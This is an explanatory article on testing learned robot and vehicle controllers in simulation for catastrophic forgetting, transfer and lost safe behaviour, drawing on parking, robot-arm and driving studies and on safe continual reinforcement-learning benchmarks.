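# Testing learned controllers for catastrophic forgetting and transfer with held-out simulation environments and scenarios

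## Learned controllers, simulators and safety evidence

A learned controller is software that operates a machine using a rule acquired through trial and error, rather than one written by an engineer. Many learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts itself to score higher. Engineers use this method for driving, wheeled and legged robots, and industrial processes. A controller trained this way can lose an ability when developers train it further, and it can fail in conditions it never met in training. Developers look for both faults in simulation by re-running situations from earlier training and by testing the finished controller on situations they kept out of training.

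### A delivery vehicle

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents a small example in which a simulated vehicle with a left and a right wheel has to carry goods to a destination. The environment contains eight unsafe zones, where the goods may be harmed if the vehicle lingers, and one obstacle, which ends the mission if the vehicle hits it. The vehicle has 48 range sensors, 16 each for the destination, the unsafe zones and the obstacle. At every timestep, the controller takes in the 48 readings and outputs a speed for each wheel.

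The policy is the rule that turns the readings into wheel speeds. Here it is a neural network, a large formula containing numbers that training adjusts. An episode is one run. Each training episode starts with the vehicle, destination, zones and obstacle in random positions, and ends when the vehicle arrives, crashes or uses up 500 timesteps. After each timestep, the vehicle receives a reward proportional to how much closer it has moved to the destination. A second network learns from these rewards to estimate how much reward will follow a given action in a given position, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. Imrie and colleagues initially planned 500 training episodes. Developers can save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, at any point and return to it later.

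Cost is a count or measure of safety violations. In the example, the designers subtract 0.1 from the reward for each timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision, so the policy learns from a single number. This is simple, but progress can offset the penalties, so the total can rise while safety gets worse. Twenty timesteps in the zones, roughly the stay at which the designers' hazard analysis found a substantial risk to the goods, lose 2 points, a fifth of the penalty for a collision. Whether a shortcut through a zone earns back those 2 points depends on the scale that the designers chose for the progress reward. Testers do better to keep cost and reward separate, and Imrie and colleagues log collisions and time in unsafe zones beside the total reward.

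### Reward and cost as a decision problem

Researchers describe problems of this kind as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) lists its five parts: the possible states of the world, the actions open to the controller, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward, and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy assigns a probability to every action in each state. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average total reward over a run, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor once for every timestep until it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 timesteps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

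Real controllers fit this scheme only roughly, because they act on what they sense. The delivery vehicle fails if it runs out of energy on the way, but its 48 readings don't include the energy level, so its policy cannot hurry when the battery is low.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each state and action, and a limit d on the expected total cost J_c(π) of a policy π. The goal is to find the policy that maximises expected return J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d. A common method is to train the policy on reward minus weighted cost and adjust the weight during training. The algorithm raises the weight when the expected cost is over the limit and lowers it when the expected cost is under the limit. The designers of the delivery vehicle also trained on reward with a weighted penalty, but they fixed the weights by hand and trained without a limit on cost.

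The limit applies to an average. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), a constrained process therefore gives only statistical guarantees, and individual violations remain possible. If the limit is 10 timesteps in an unsafe zone per episode, a policy can meet it by staying out of the zone for nineteen episodes and being in it for 200 timesteps in the twentieth. An average limit is unsuitable for some hazards. Kushwaha and colleagues mention motor torque, which can ruin the hardware if it exceeds its limit once, and the distance between a car and whatever is in front of it. Such constraints have to hold at every timestep, and engineers often enforce them with a separate filter that blocks unsafe actions.

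*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines expected reward and expected cost under the system's true dynamics, which the learner does not know. A developer who measures cost in a simulator gets the cost under the simulator's dynamics, and still has to argue that it matches the cost under the true dynamics.

### Why training happens in simulators

A policy learns to avoid collisions largely by colliding during training, and Imrie and colleagues give the risk and expense of real-world trial and error as a main reason for training in simulation. The robotic guide dog in *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) learned to follow pavements in a simulator that generated random paths, junctions, walls, obstacles and pedestrians around the robot and its handler.

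Reinforcement learning also needs an enormous number of trials. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Micromobility through Scalable Urban Simulation*, built a simulator for small machines in public spaces, including a wheeled delivery robot. It runs 256 different city scenes at once on a single graphics processor and produces 1,800 to 2,600 frames a second. The variety of scenes seems to matter as much as the speed. When the task was to steer around fixed obstacles, the success rate rose from 5.1% to 83.2% as the number of training scenes increased from 1 to 1,024, which is more than anyone could build as physical streets for training.

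A simulator lets developers test two checkpoints in exactly the same situation, provided they keep good records. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out a method for arguing the safety of machine-learned components. They ask developers to record a simulator's configuration so that they can repeat a run. They also point out that every simulation simplifies the world, and ask developers to identify the simplifications and show that none of them matters for safety.

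An environment is the simulated world in which a policy acts, including its physics, map and sensors. A scenario is one kind of situation within that world, and an episode is a single run of a scenario with its own random starting conditions. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) used one environment, a simulated car park, with four scenarios: perpendicular bays, bays slanted at 25 degrees, bays slanted at 50 degrees, and parallel parking. Each attempt to park was an episode, which ended when the car was in its bay, crashed or ran out of time.

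To track training on a single scenario, Nolle and colleagues ran the current policy through 30 episodes every 10,000 training steps and recorded the share that succeeded. A success rate measured this way is an estimate of how well one policy does in one scenario. With 30 episodes, a single lucky success raises it by more than three percentage points.

The literature uses terms like "task" and "environment" loosely. Nolle and colleagues mostly call their four scenarios "tasks", and Wu and colleagues call each of their 256 parallel scenes an "environment". It helps to check whether the physics, the kind of situation, or only the random draw changed between runs.

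### Training, validation and test

Machine-learning developers divide their data into training, validation and test sets. The policy learns in the training scenarios. Developers keep the validation scenarios out of training and use them to choose which checkpoint to keep or which settings to train with. They do not use the test scenarios for training or for any choice about the policy. In most machine learning the sets contain stored examples, but in reinforcement learning the simulator produces examples as the policy acts, so developers have to divide the scenarios or the ranges of settings from which the simulator draws them.

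Choosing a checkpoint by its score is a mild form of training, so the chosen checkpoint needs a separate test set. Suppose twenty checkpoints each have a true success rate of 80%, and a developer tests each on 30 random episodes. By luck alone, the best of the twenty scores will average about 92%. A developer who reports that score overstates the policy's success rate by about twelve points, even though nothing in the procedure looks improper. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new episodes will give about 80%.

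A test can use new episodes without covering new scenarios, though. For the developers' own test of the delivery vehicle, Imrie and colleagues specified 1,000 trials with every object placed at random, as in training. Such a test measures how well the policy performs in the kind of scenario it was trained on, not how it would perform in a yard with two obstacles or a moving obstacle. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* calls for separate test data and for evidence that covers all the operating scenarios the developers have defined.

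To safety engineers, "validation" means confirming that a product is fit for its intended use, which conflicts with the meaning above. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encountered this conflict in its draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). WCG, a clinical-research company, explains that AI developers use the word for tuning a model or selecting data. The FDA means "confirmation by examination and provision of objective evidence" that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. WCG advises manufacturers to keep tuning out of the validation they submit to the agency. European vehicle law uses the engineers' meaning in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which includes criteria for judging a manufacturer's "validation results from virtual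 toolchains", that is, from simulation.

Confusing the two senses of "validation" can do harm, because a developer may offer validation scores as proof of fitness when those scores come from the same runs used to select the controller. From here on, "validation" means choosing among checkpoints or settings, and "confirming fitness for use" refers to the engineering sense.

### Operating conditions and the safety argument

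Any claim that a controller is safe holds only under certain conditions. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. The European Commission's examples include limits on environment, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. For the delivery vehicle, the domain would include eight unsafe zones, a single obstacle and a starting supply of 250 units of energy. BSI (2023), the British standards body, separates this domain from the area where a system operates, which may contain conditions its designers didn't provide for. The distinction matters when a tester picks unseen scenarios, because a failure inside the domain is a defect, while a failure outside it gives the operator a reason to keep the vehicle away from such places or ask for more training.

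An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and ties each of these to test results, analyses or records. Makers of driverless vehicles increasingly need one. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The proposal for these rules, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document a safety case and to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. The adopted rules also require the simulation tools to meet strict credibility criteria, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

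One safety requirement for the delivery vehicle is that it reaches its destination with energy to spare in at least 60% of missions. It did so in 60.2% of the developers' 1,000 simulated trials. Concluding that the vehicle meets the requirement depends on showing that the trials resemble the missions, that the simulated vehicle behaves like the physical one, and that 1,000 trials are enough. Imrie and colleagues assume that the simulator matches the vehicle, which is acceptable in a worked example. But 1,000 trials are weaker evidence than they seem. The sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points, so a vehicle with a true rate of 59%, which fails the requirement, could easily have produced the same figure.

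Such evidence also applies only to the checkpoint that was tested. If the developers train the policy further so that it can make deliveries in a yard with moving forklifts, the 1,000 trials describe a policy that is no longer in use. Further training can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities, and what a policy learned in one yard may not transfer to another. New tests therefore have to check whether the controller can still do what it did before and whether it can handle tasks it never practised.

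## What catastrophic forgetting is in a controller, and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training a policy on something new destroys much of an ability it already had. For example, the delivery vehicle might begin to crash in its original yard after training among forklifts. Developers check for this with retention tests, which run the new checkpoint on earlier training scenarios.

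### How training on one task damages another

A neural-network policy uses the same adjustable numbers, called weights, to produce its actions in every situation. At each training step, the algorithm calculates the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the error on the current data fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The gradient is calculated only from the current data, so the policy's behaviour in situations missing from that data changes as a side effect.

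*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) tests whether a training step will harm an earlier task. Let g be the gradient of the error on the current task and g_k the gradient on an earlier task k. A small step of size α against g changes the error on task k by about −α⟨g, g_k⟩, where ⟨g, g_k⟩ is the inner product. The step improves the current task, and it also improves the earlier task if the inner product is positive but harms it if the inner product is negative. The method stores some examples of each earlier task to compute g_k, and replaces any harmful step with the nearest harmless one. Ordinary training doesn't compute g_k, so it can't detect or replace harmful steps.

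Once a policy has fully learned the old task, g_k is close to zero and this first approximation is of little use. Forgetting then depends on how sharply the old error rises as the weights move away from their old values. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) approximate the old error after a change Δ in the weights as L_old(θ) + ½ΔᵀFΔ, where θ is the old weights and F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the old behaviour is to each weight. They measured how far the gradients of new robot-arm tasks pointed along sensitive directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. They got 0.02 for a pretrained model with 7 billion weights and 0.16 for a network with 12 million. In a space with billions of dimensions, two directions are usually almost perpendicular, so a large model has more room to change without disturbing what it already does.

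Reinforcement learning makes forgetting worse, because the policy's own actions determine its training data. Once the policy stops reaching some part of the environment, it gets no more data from there, so nothing corrects the drift in its behaviour.

### Other reasons for a low score

The simplest way to show forgetting is to test an earlier and a later checkpoint in the same scenario, with the same simulator settings and starting conditions. If the earlier checkpoint succeeds and the later one fails over enough episodes, the training in between caused the loss in performance. A low score from the later checkpoint alone doesn't prove forgetting, because the controller may never have handled that scenario well.

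If both fail, the policy may never have learned the scenario, in which case its score was already low when training on that scenario ended. Alternatively, the environment may have changed. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (Ferguson and Law, 2018) gives the example of a battery-powered model car, whose response depends on the battery's voltage and the roughness of the floor. The car may drive badly on a weak battery even though its policy's weights haven't changed. A simulator update can have the same effect, which is another reason to record the simulator's configuration.

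Loss of plasticity is a gradual decline in a policy's ability to learn new tasks. It can occur even when the policy keeps every old skill. Hu and colleagues point out that methods for protecting old skills often cause it, because they restrict changes to the weights. Developers can detect it by comparing how well the policy learns a new task with how well a newly initialized network learns the same task.

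Retention tests measure behaviour, so a policy that fails one may still have much of what it needs to do the task. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) studies large robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A few further training steps on an old task restored skills that these policies seemed to have lost. Until a policy gets this training, however, the robot still fails at the task.

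### The performance matrix and backward transfer

Suppose developers train a policy on T tasks in turn, where a task is a scenario or group of scenarios that makes up one stage of training. After each stage they test the policy on all T tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato put the results in a matrix R, in which R(i,j) is the performance on task j after training through task i. An invented example with three tasks could look like this:

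| | Tested on task 1 | Tested on task 2 | Tested on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 95% | 30% | 5% |
| After training on task 2 | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| After training on task 3 | 20% | 50% | 60% |

Each row contains one checkpoint's scores, and each column contains the scores on one task over the course of training. The diagonal holds the score on each task just after the policy trained on it. Entries below the diagonal measure retention of earlier tasks. Entries above it are scores on tasks the policy has not yet trained on, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use to measure forward transfer.

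By the end of training, the score on task j has changed by R(T,j) − R(j,j). The last task has no later training to damage it, so its change is zero by definition. Averaging over the other T − 1 tasks gives backward transfer:

BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ [R(T,j) − R(j,j)], for j = 1 to T−1

In the example, task 1 fell by 75 points and task 2 by 40, so backward transfer is −57.5 points, or −0.575. A negative value means later training harmed earlier tasks on average, and a positive value means it helped them. The mediocre 60% on task 3 does not affect the result.

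Nolle and colleagues use this formula in their parking study but describe the indices in reverse, with R(i,j) as performance on task i after learning task j. R(T,i) would then be the success rate on the last task after training on task i, and the formula would not measure forgetting. From here on, the first index is the stage of training and the second is the task being tested, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define them.

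Robotics researchers often report negative backward transfer, which reverses the sign of backward transfer so that a higher number means more forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* also averages each task's drop in performance over all later checkpoints, so a skill that disappears and then returns still counts as partly forgotten.

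### The parking study

Nolle and colleagues trained a simulated car for 500,000 steps on each of their four parking scenarios in turn, starting with perpendicular bays, then the two slanted layouts, and finally parallel parking. They chose the reward and the training settings using only perpendicular parking, to imitate developers who don't know what tasks will come later.

They compared three algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is on-policy: it learns from episodes run by the current policy and then discards them. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy: it stores past experience in a replay buffer and keeps learning from random samples of it. Drama first learns a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do next, and then trains a PPO policy on experience generated by that model. The results are averages over five runs for PPO and SAC and three for Drama.

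When training moved from perpendicular bays to 25-degree bays, success at perpendicular parking fell drastically for PPO and Drama. PPO's backward transfer over the whole sequence was −0.904, meaning its success rate on the first three tasks ended about 90 percentage points lower than just after it trained on each, close to the largest fall possible. Drama's world model did not protect it from forgetting. Nolle and colleagues suggest that a model of how the car moves may be useful for every task, but the policy trained inside it is still specific to the current task.

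SAC kept its skill at perpendicular parking for much longer and began to lose it at around step 1.25 million. Its replay buffer held a million samples and discarded the oldest first. Until step 1 million, the buffer still held all the perpendicular parking data, so SAC was in effect training on old and new tasks together. If each step adds one sample, new data had replaced half the perpendicular parking data by step 1.25 million and all of it by step 1.5 million. This timing fits the explanation that the stored data had been preserving the skill.

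To test whether the network was too small to hold four skills, Nolle and colleagues interleaved the training, drawing the task for each new episode at random from all four. Each task got about 500,000 of the 2 million steps, as in the sequence. All three algorithms reached success rates similar to those of policies trained on one task alone. The networks therefore had enough capacity, and the losses in the sequential runs came from the order of the training data. Interleaving isn't a general remedy, because developers must have all the tasks at the start.

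All three algorithms did poorly at parallel parking even when they trained on nothing else, and PPO levelled off at around 60% after a million steps. Parallel parking came last in the main sequence, so no later training could have damaged it. Nolle and colleagues traced the difficulty to the reward, which depended partly on the difference between the car's heading and the target heading. A car facing the wrong way along a parallel bay had to turn through 180 degrees to earn full reward, although it would have been just as well parked without turning. When they rewarded both directions equally, the car learned to stop beside the bay, but it learned to park only after they also retuned the training settings. A tester who saw only the final scores could easily have mistaken the poor parallel parking for forgetting.

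Reversing the order, with parallel parking first, again produced forgetting. The policies also reached lower success rates on the perpendicular and slanted bays than policies trained on those tasks alone. One explanation Nolle and colleagues offer is that early difficulty with parallel parking left a bias that made later tasks harder to learn. This resembles a loss of plasticity, and it appears as low values on the matrix's diagonal.

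### Elastic weight consolidation and replay

Nolle and colleagues also tried to protect PPO with elastic weight consolidation, a method from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). It adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_i is its value at the end of training on the old task. F_i is the weight's entry in the Fisher information matrix and estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. The 2016 paper compares the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value. Important weights have stiff springs, unimportant ones can move freely, and λ sets the overall stiffness. To avoid storing a set of springs for every past task, Nolle and colleagues combined them into one set and added a second setting, γ, that controls how fast the older ones weaken.

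The best backward transfer was −0.764, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. That is better than −0.904, but still an average loss of 76 points. With γ at 0.9, raising λ from 0.5 to 10 changed backward transfer by less than 0.01. Stronger constraints preserve more of the old behaviour but leave less freedom to learn, and other researchers have also struggled to find a value that achieves both.

Replay has done better in other experiments. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, two large robot policies learned tasks in sequence by imitating demonstrations. Without protection, their negative backward transfer was between 0.56 and 0.76. Elastic weight consolidation left it between 0.54 and 0.77. Replaying 1,000 stored samples from each earlier task, about a fifth of the data, brought it to between −0.07 and 0.08. With only 100 samples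 per task, the large policies forgot fairly little, scoring 0.1 to 0.2, while small policies without pretraining scored 0.4 to 0.5.

These policies kept a fixed number of samples per task, so they did not gradually lose old data the way SAC's buffer did. However, the storage they need grows with the number of tasks.

PPO can't easily reuse old episodes, because its updates assume that the current policy produced the data. Nolle and colleagues therefore doubt that replay suits it. Developers can instead store situations from the old task together with the old policy's choice of action, and penalise the new policy for choosing differently. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, used this method with PPO in a video game and found that it protected old skills better than elastic weight consolidation did.

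### What backward transfer leaves out

Backward transfer compares the final score on each task with the score just after training on it, so a policy that never learned a task can show little forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* reports an average success rate of 66% for a robot policy trained from scratch and 86% for a pretrained one. With replay, both had slightly better than zero forgetting, so backward transfer alone would rank them as equals. In a more extreme case, the negative backward transfer of Hu and colleagues' 12-million-weight network was only 11.4 points, but its average success rate ended at 13.1%, 53.7 points lower than before the sequence began.

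That starting level matters to anyone updating a controller already in service. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, started with two driving planners, which choose a car's path, and updated each on seven groups of recorded driving scenes in turn. The planners learned by imitating recorded drivers rather than by reinforcement. Li and colleagues added a row 0 to the matrix for the planner as it stood before any update. The total change on task j then splits into two parts:

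R(T,j) − R(0,j) = [R(j,j) − R(0,j)] + [R(T,j) − R(j,j)]

The first part is the change up to the point when the planner has just trained on task j, and the second is the change after that. Backward transfer covers only the second. Li and colleagues averaged twelve runs of one of the planners, PlanTF, using a simulator's driving score from 0 to 1. The first part was −0.130 and backward transfer was −0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. PlanTF had therefore forgotten nothing as measured by backward transfer, even though it scored 0.135 lower than the planner in service. Nearly all of that loss was already present when each group had just been learned.

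An average can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. Over the same twelve runs, Li and colleagues made 576 comparisons on individual scenarios from earlier groups. PlanTF newly failed in 116 of them and newly passed in 117, so its overall pass rate barely changed. Not all of these changes are due to forgetting, because two runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios. Developers therefore need to measure the variation between seeds before they blame an update for each new failure.

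### Forgetting when the task stays the same

A controller may forget even when it keeps training on the same task. Ferguson and Law (2018) trained a simulated car to reach a target while avoiding walls and another car that moved randomly. The trained car still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of steps. They suspected that as the policy improved and crashes became rare, the training data contained fewer of the situations that lead to crashes, and the policy began to forget how to handle those situations.

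To test a remedy, they saved the starting position of every episode that ended in a negative reward and began some later episodes from those positions. The car drove more cautiously, but its average reward didn't improve. This doesn't settle whether their explanation is right, because rare crashes barely affect the average. They scored a crash as −1 and reaching the target as +1, so if the car crashed once in a hundred episodes, turning every crash into a success would raise the average by only 0.02. Counting crashes would have been a better test.

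Wołczyk and colleagues gave much firmer evidence in 2024. They divided a task's situations into those the policy meets soon after the start and those it reaches only after mastering the early ones. A pretrained policy may already be good at the later situations, but it gets no data from them while it practises the early ones, and the shared weights drift.

In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg from a wall and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The pretrained policy could do the last two stages but not the first two. After 100,000 steps of further training, its success rate on the final stage had fallen to zero. It still gave high probability to some of the correct actions, but losing part of the skill was enough to make the whole movement fail. When the arm eventually reached the later stages again, it relearned them slowly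 and arrived at a different solution. When training included stored examples of the old behaviour, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of episodes.

Similarly, in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a policy pretrained on the seventh room onwards lost much of its skill there while learning to get through the earlier rooms. In both cases the task stayed the same throughout further training, and only the situations the policy visited changed.

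*MindDrive* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a newer driving study, may show the same effect. It trained a model to imitate driving and then improved it by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Two passes of reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate from 49.30% to 55.09%, but further passes cut it to 45.12%, below its level before reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues attribute the fall to catastrophic forgetting. A penalty for departing from the original model's decisions helped, since two passes without it gave only 46.73%. But the model was trained by reinforcement learning on just 44 routes and tested on 220, so it may also have adapted too closely to the training routes. Counting the routes it succeeded on after two passes but failed later would show how much it had lost.

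### Task difference, task order and the kind of learner

Evidence is mixed on whether a learner forgets more when a new task differs more from the old one. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), a classifier forgot more of its first task when a later task shared fewer categories with it. Reinforcement learners, unlike classifiers, choose their own data, and the evidence for them is less consistent. Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple learners to find short routes through networks of points, then trained them on more or less similar networks. Forgetting varied irregularly, and similarity had no statistically significant effect of its own. Wołczyk and colleagues cite earlier work in which moderately similar tasks caused the most forgetting.

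Part of the difficulty is deciding which tasks count as similar. Nolle and colleagues expected their four parking tasks to be similar because only the angle of the bays changed, but parallel parking turned out to require different manoeuvres. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the distance between two tasks as the difference between their best policies, or between the expected long-term rewards of those policies. This measure would capture the extra manoeuvring, but developers can compute it only after solving both tasks, so it is of little use for predicting what an update will do.

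Sun and colleagues also define forgetting as a change in the policy. They measure how much the old and new policies' action probabilities differ in each situation the old policy visited in the old task, then average the differences, giving more weight to situations the old policy visited often. Weighting by the new policy's visits instead could miss large changes in situations it no longer reaches. The measure can give early warning of forgetting, but it can't replace a retention test, because two policies can act differently and still both park the car.

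In *ContinualDrive*, training on a single group of scenes, labelled "stationary", caused most of the loss in accuracy in the second planner, Diffusion Planner. Li and colleagues updated this planner by training small added modules while keeping its original weights fixed. Training on the "stationary" group increased the planner's average error in predicting the car's path on the other six groups by 8 to 10 metres, whether that group came first, fourth or last. Training on the next group, if there was one, largely reversed the increase. Tests after every stage therefore revealed the collapse in every order, but the final test showed it only when the "stationary" group came last.

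Forgetting also depends on the kind of learner. Hu and colleagues trained large pretrained robot policies on one task after another by on-policy reinforcement learning, keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of added weights. Negative backward transfer stayed below 2 points, even when they changed the order of the tasks. It rose to 78.7 points when they replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of demonstrations, and to 40.9 when they trained all the weights. Nolle and colleagues' PPO policy also learned on-policy, but from scratch, and it forgot almost everything, so on-policy training does not prevent forgetting by itself. Outside simulation, *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports severe forgetting in large robot policies that learned from successive sets of real-world demonstrations, and argues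 that existing evaluations overstate such policies' resistance to forgetting.

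## Losing safe behaviour while task performance holds

Backward transfer and related measures of forgetting usually track success rates, rewards or driving scores. A policy can maintain all of these and still become dangerous. Suppose the delivery vehicle reaches its destination in 95% of episodes before and after it trains among forklifts, but its average time in unsafe zones rises from 5 timesteps to 40. Its backward transfer on success is zero, even though it now puts the goods at serious risk.

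Measuring only task completion can miss unsafe behaviour in physical robots. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports on robot policies that completed about 80% of their tasks both with and without a filter that prevented unsafe movements. Without the filter, the robots were in an unsafe state 56% of the time, and every run included a safety violation.

A retention test therefore has to score cost as well as reward. One way is to keep a cost matrix C alongside the performance matrix, where C(i,j) is the average cost on task j after training through task i. If C(T,j) − C(j,j) is positive, the policy has become less safe on task j since training on it.

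### Two conditions for a safe update

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, set two conditions for a policy π that learns a series of tasks:

- J_k(π) ≥ J_k(π*_k) − ε for every earlier task k
- J_c,k(π) ≤ d_k for every earlier task k and for the current task

J_k, J_c,k and d_k are the expected return, expected cost and cost limit for task k. π*_k is the best policy the learner had when it trained on that task, and ε is the loss of return the developers will tolerate. If a task has several kinds of cost, each has its own limit.

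The reward condition compares the policy with its own earlier performance, while the cost condition compares it with a fixed limit. A policy that always broke the limit on task 1 therefore fails the cost condition even if it has got no worse, and one whose cost doubles still passes if it stays under the limit. Developers need the limit to decide whether to accept an update, and the change in cost to find out whether the update made the policy less safe.

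### Eight training methods on three benchmarks

Coursey and colleagues compared eight training methods in simulation, each with five random seeds. Their first benchmark uses HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot that earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost of 1 for every timestep above 3.21 metres per second. Every million timesteps, the robot loses its front or back leg or gets the missing leg back. The second benchmark is similar but uses a four-legged robot called Ant, which loses two legs at a time.

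In the third, Safe Continual World, a robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three tasks. It trains for 2 million timesteps on each visit to a task. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target, and the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees.

PPO served as the baseline. Three methods came from safe reinforcement learning. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts policy updates to those whose predicted cost stays under the limit. PPO-Lag adjusts a weight on cost during training, and CPPO-PID also bases this adjustment on how fast the cost is rising and how long it has been too high. Two more methods extended PPO, one with elastic weight consolidation and the other with replay.

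Coursey and colleagues developed the last two methods themselves. Safe EWC uses elastic weight consolidation and subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) leaves the reward unchanged and protects weights less if they mattered mainly for costly behaviour.

Each time a task came back, Coursey and colleagues compared the average reward over 20 episodes at the start of the visit with the average at the end of the previous visit. They divided the loss by the range over which reward had risen in training, so a normalized forgetting of 0.588 means that the policy lost about 59% of its improvement. Total cost is the cost that built up during training, averaged over visits to a task. The results for HalfCheetah were:

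| Method | Final reward | Normalized forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 |
| PPO with elastic weight consolidation | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| PPO with replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 |

In the table, forgetting scores and costs do not predict each other. PPO and CPPO-PID have the same forgetting score, but PPO's cost is nearly thirteen times CPPO-PID's. CPO has one of the lowest costs but by far the worst forgetting score.

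Safe EWC does well on both, although its lead in cost is uncertain. Its cost averaged 393, with a standard deviation of 452. When the front leg was missing, its cost averaged 359, compared with 39 for CPO.

A policy can also have low cost because it performs the task badly. On this benchmark, HalfCheetah earns reward for running fast and incurs cost for running too fast, so a policy that can barely run is safe, and one that forgot how to run would seem to have become safer. Replay kept cost fairly low mainly because it hardly learned the task.

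On Ant, CF-EWC had a forgetting score of only 0.006 but the highest cost, 11,208. Safe EWC had a forgetting score of 0.051 and a cost of 312. Most methods were still improving when the sequence ended, which helps explain the low forgetting scores. But CF-EWC failed to reduce violations, so leaving the weights behind unsafe behaviour free to change is not enough to make them change for the better.

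Safety was much harder to combine with success in Safe Continual World. Safe EWC had a total cost of 25,014, against 112,210 for PPO and 68,818 for CPO, but it succeeded in only 14% of attempts, compared with 89% for PPO and 85% for CPO. Its low forgetting score of 0.070 is weak evidence of retention because it had little skill to lose. CPPO-PID scored −0.618, which would normally suggest a large improvement between visits, but it succeeded in only 1% of attempts. The score means little when the range of success in its denominator is close to zero.

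The cost limit may have contributed to these failures. Coursey and colleagues trained CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID with a limit of 25, reasoning that a tilt of 25 degrees should be fine. But their formal definition applies the limit to cost summed over timesteps, and a mug lying on its side adds 90 in a single timestep. CPO still learned the tasks under the same limit.

Where a method applies its cost penalty also matters. When Coursey and colleagues moved Safe EWC's penalty from the reward to the training error, HalfCheetah's total cost rose from 393 to 6,423. They suggest that the penalty was too weak there. But every figure reported for this version is identical to that of PPO with elastic weight consolidation and no penalty, which suggests that the penalty had no effect. A recorded cost is a fixed number, so adding it to the error doesn't change the gradient used to update the policy.

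The study doesn't fully test its cost condition. Its forgetting score measures only reward or success, and its total cost includes all the violations a policy commits during training. Checking whether the policy still meets the cost limit on earlier tasks would take a retention test with training switched off.

### Why violations rise when the task changes

The rule about the mug was the same for every arm task, yet CPO's violations jumped when training first moved from the tap to the button, and again when the button task came back. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO catastrophically forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes.

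The first jump is weak evidence of forgetting. CPO had never trained to push the button, so it had never learned a safe way to push it that it could forget. What it had learned about avoiding the mug while reaching for the tap didn't carry over to a new movement, which is better described as a failure of transfer.

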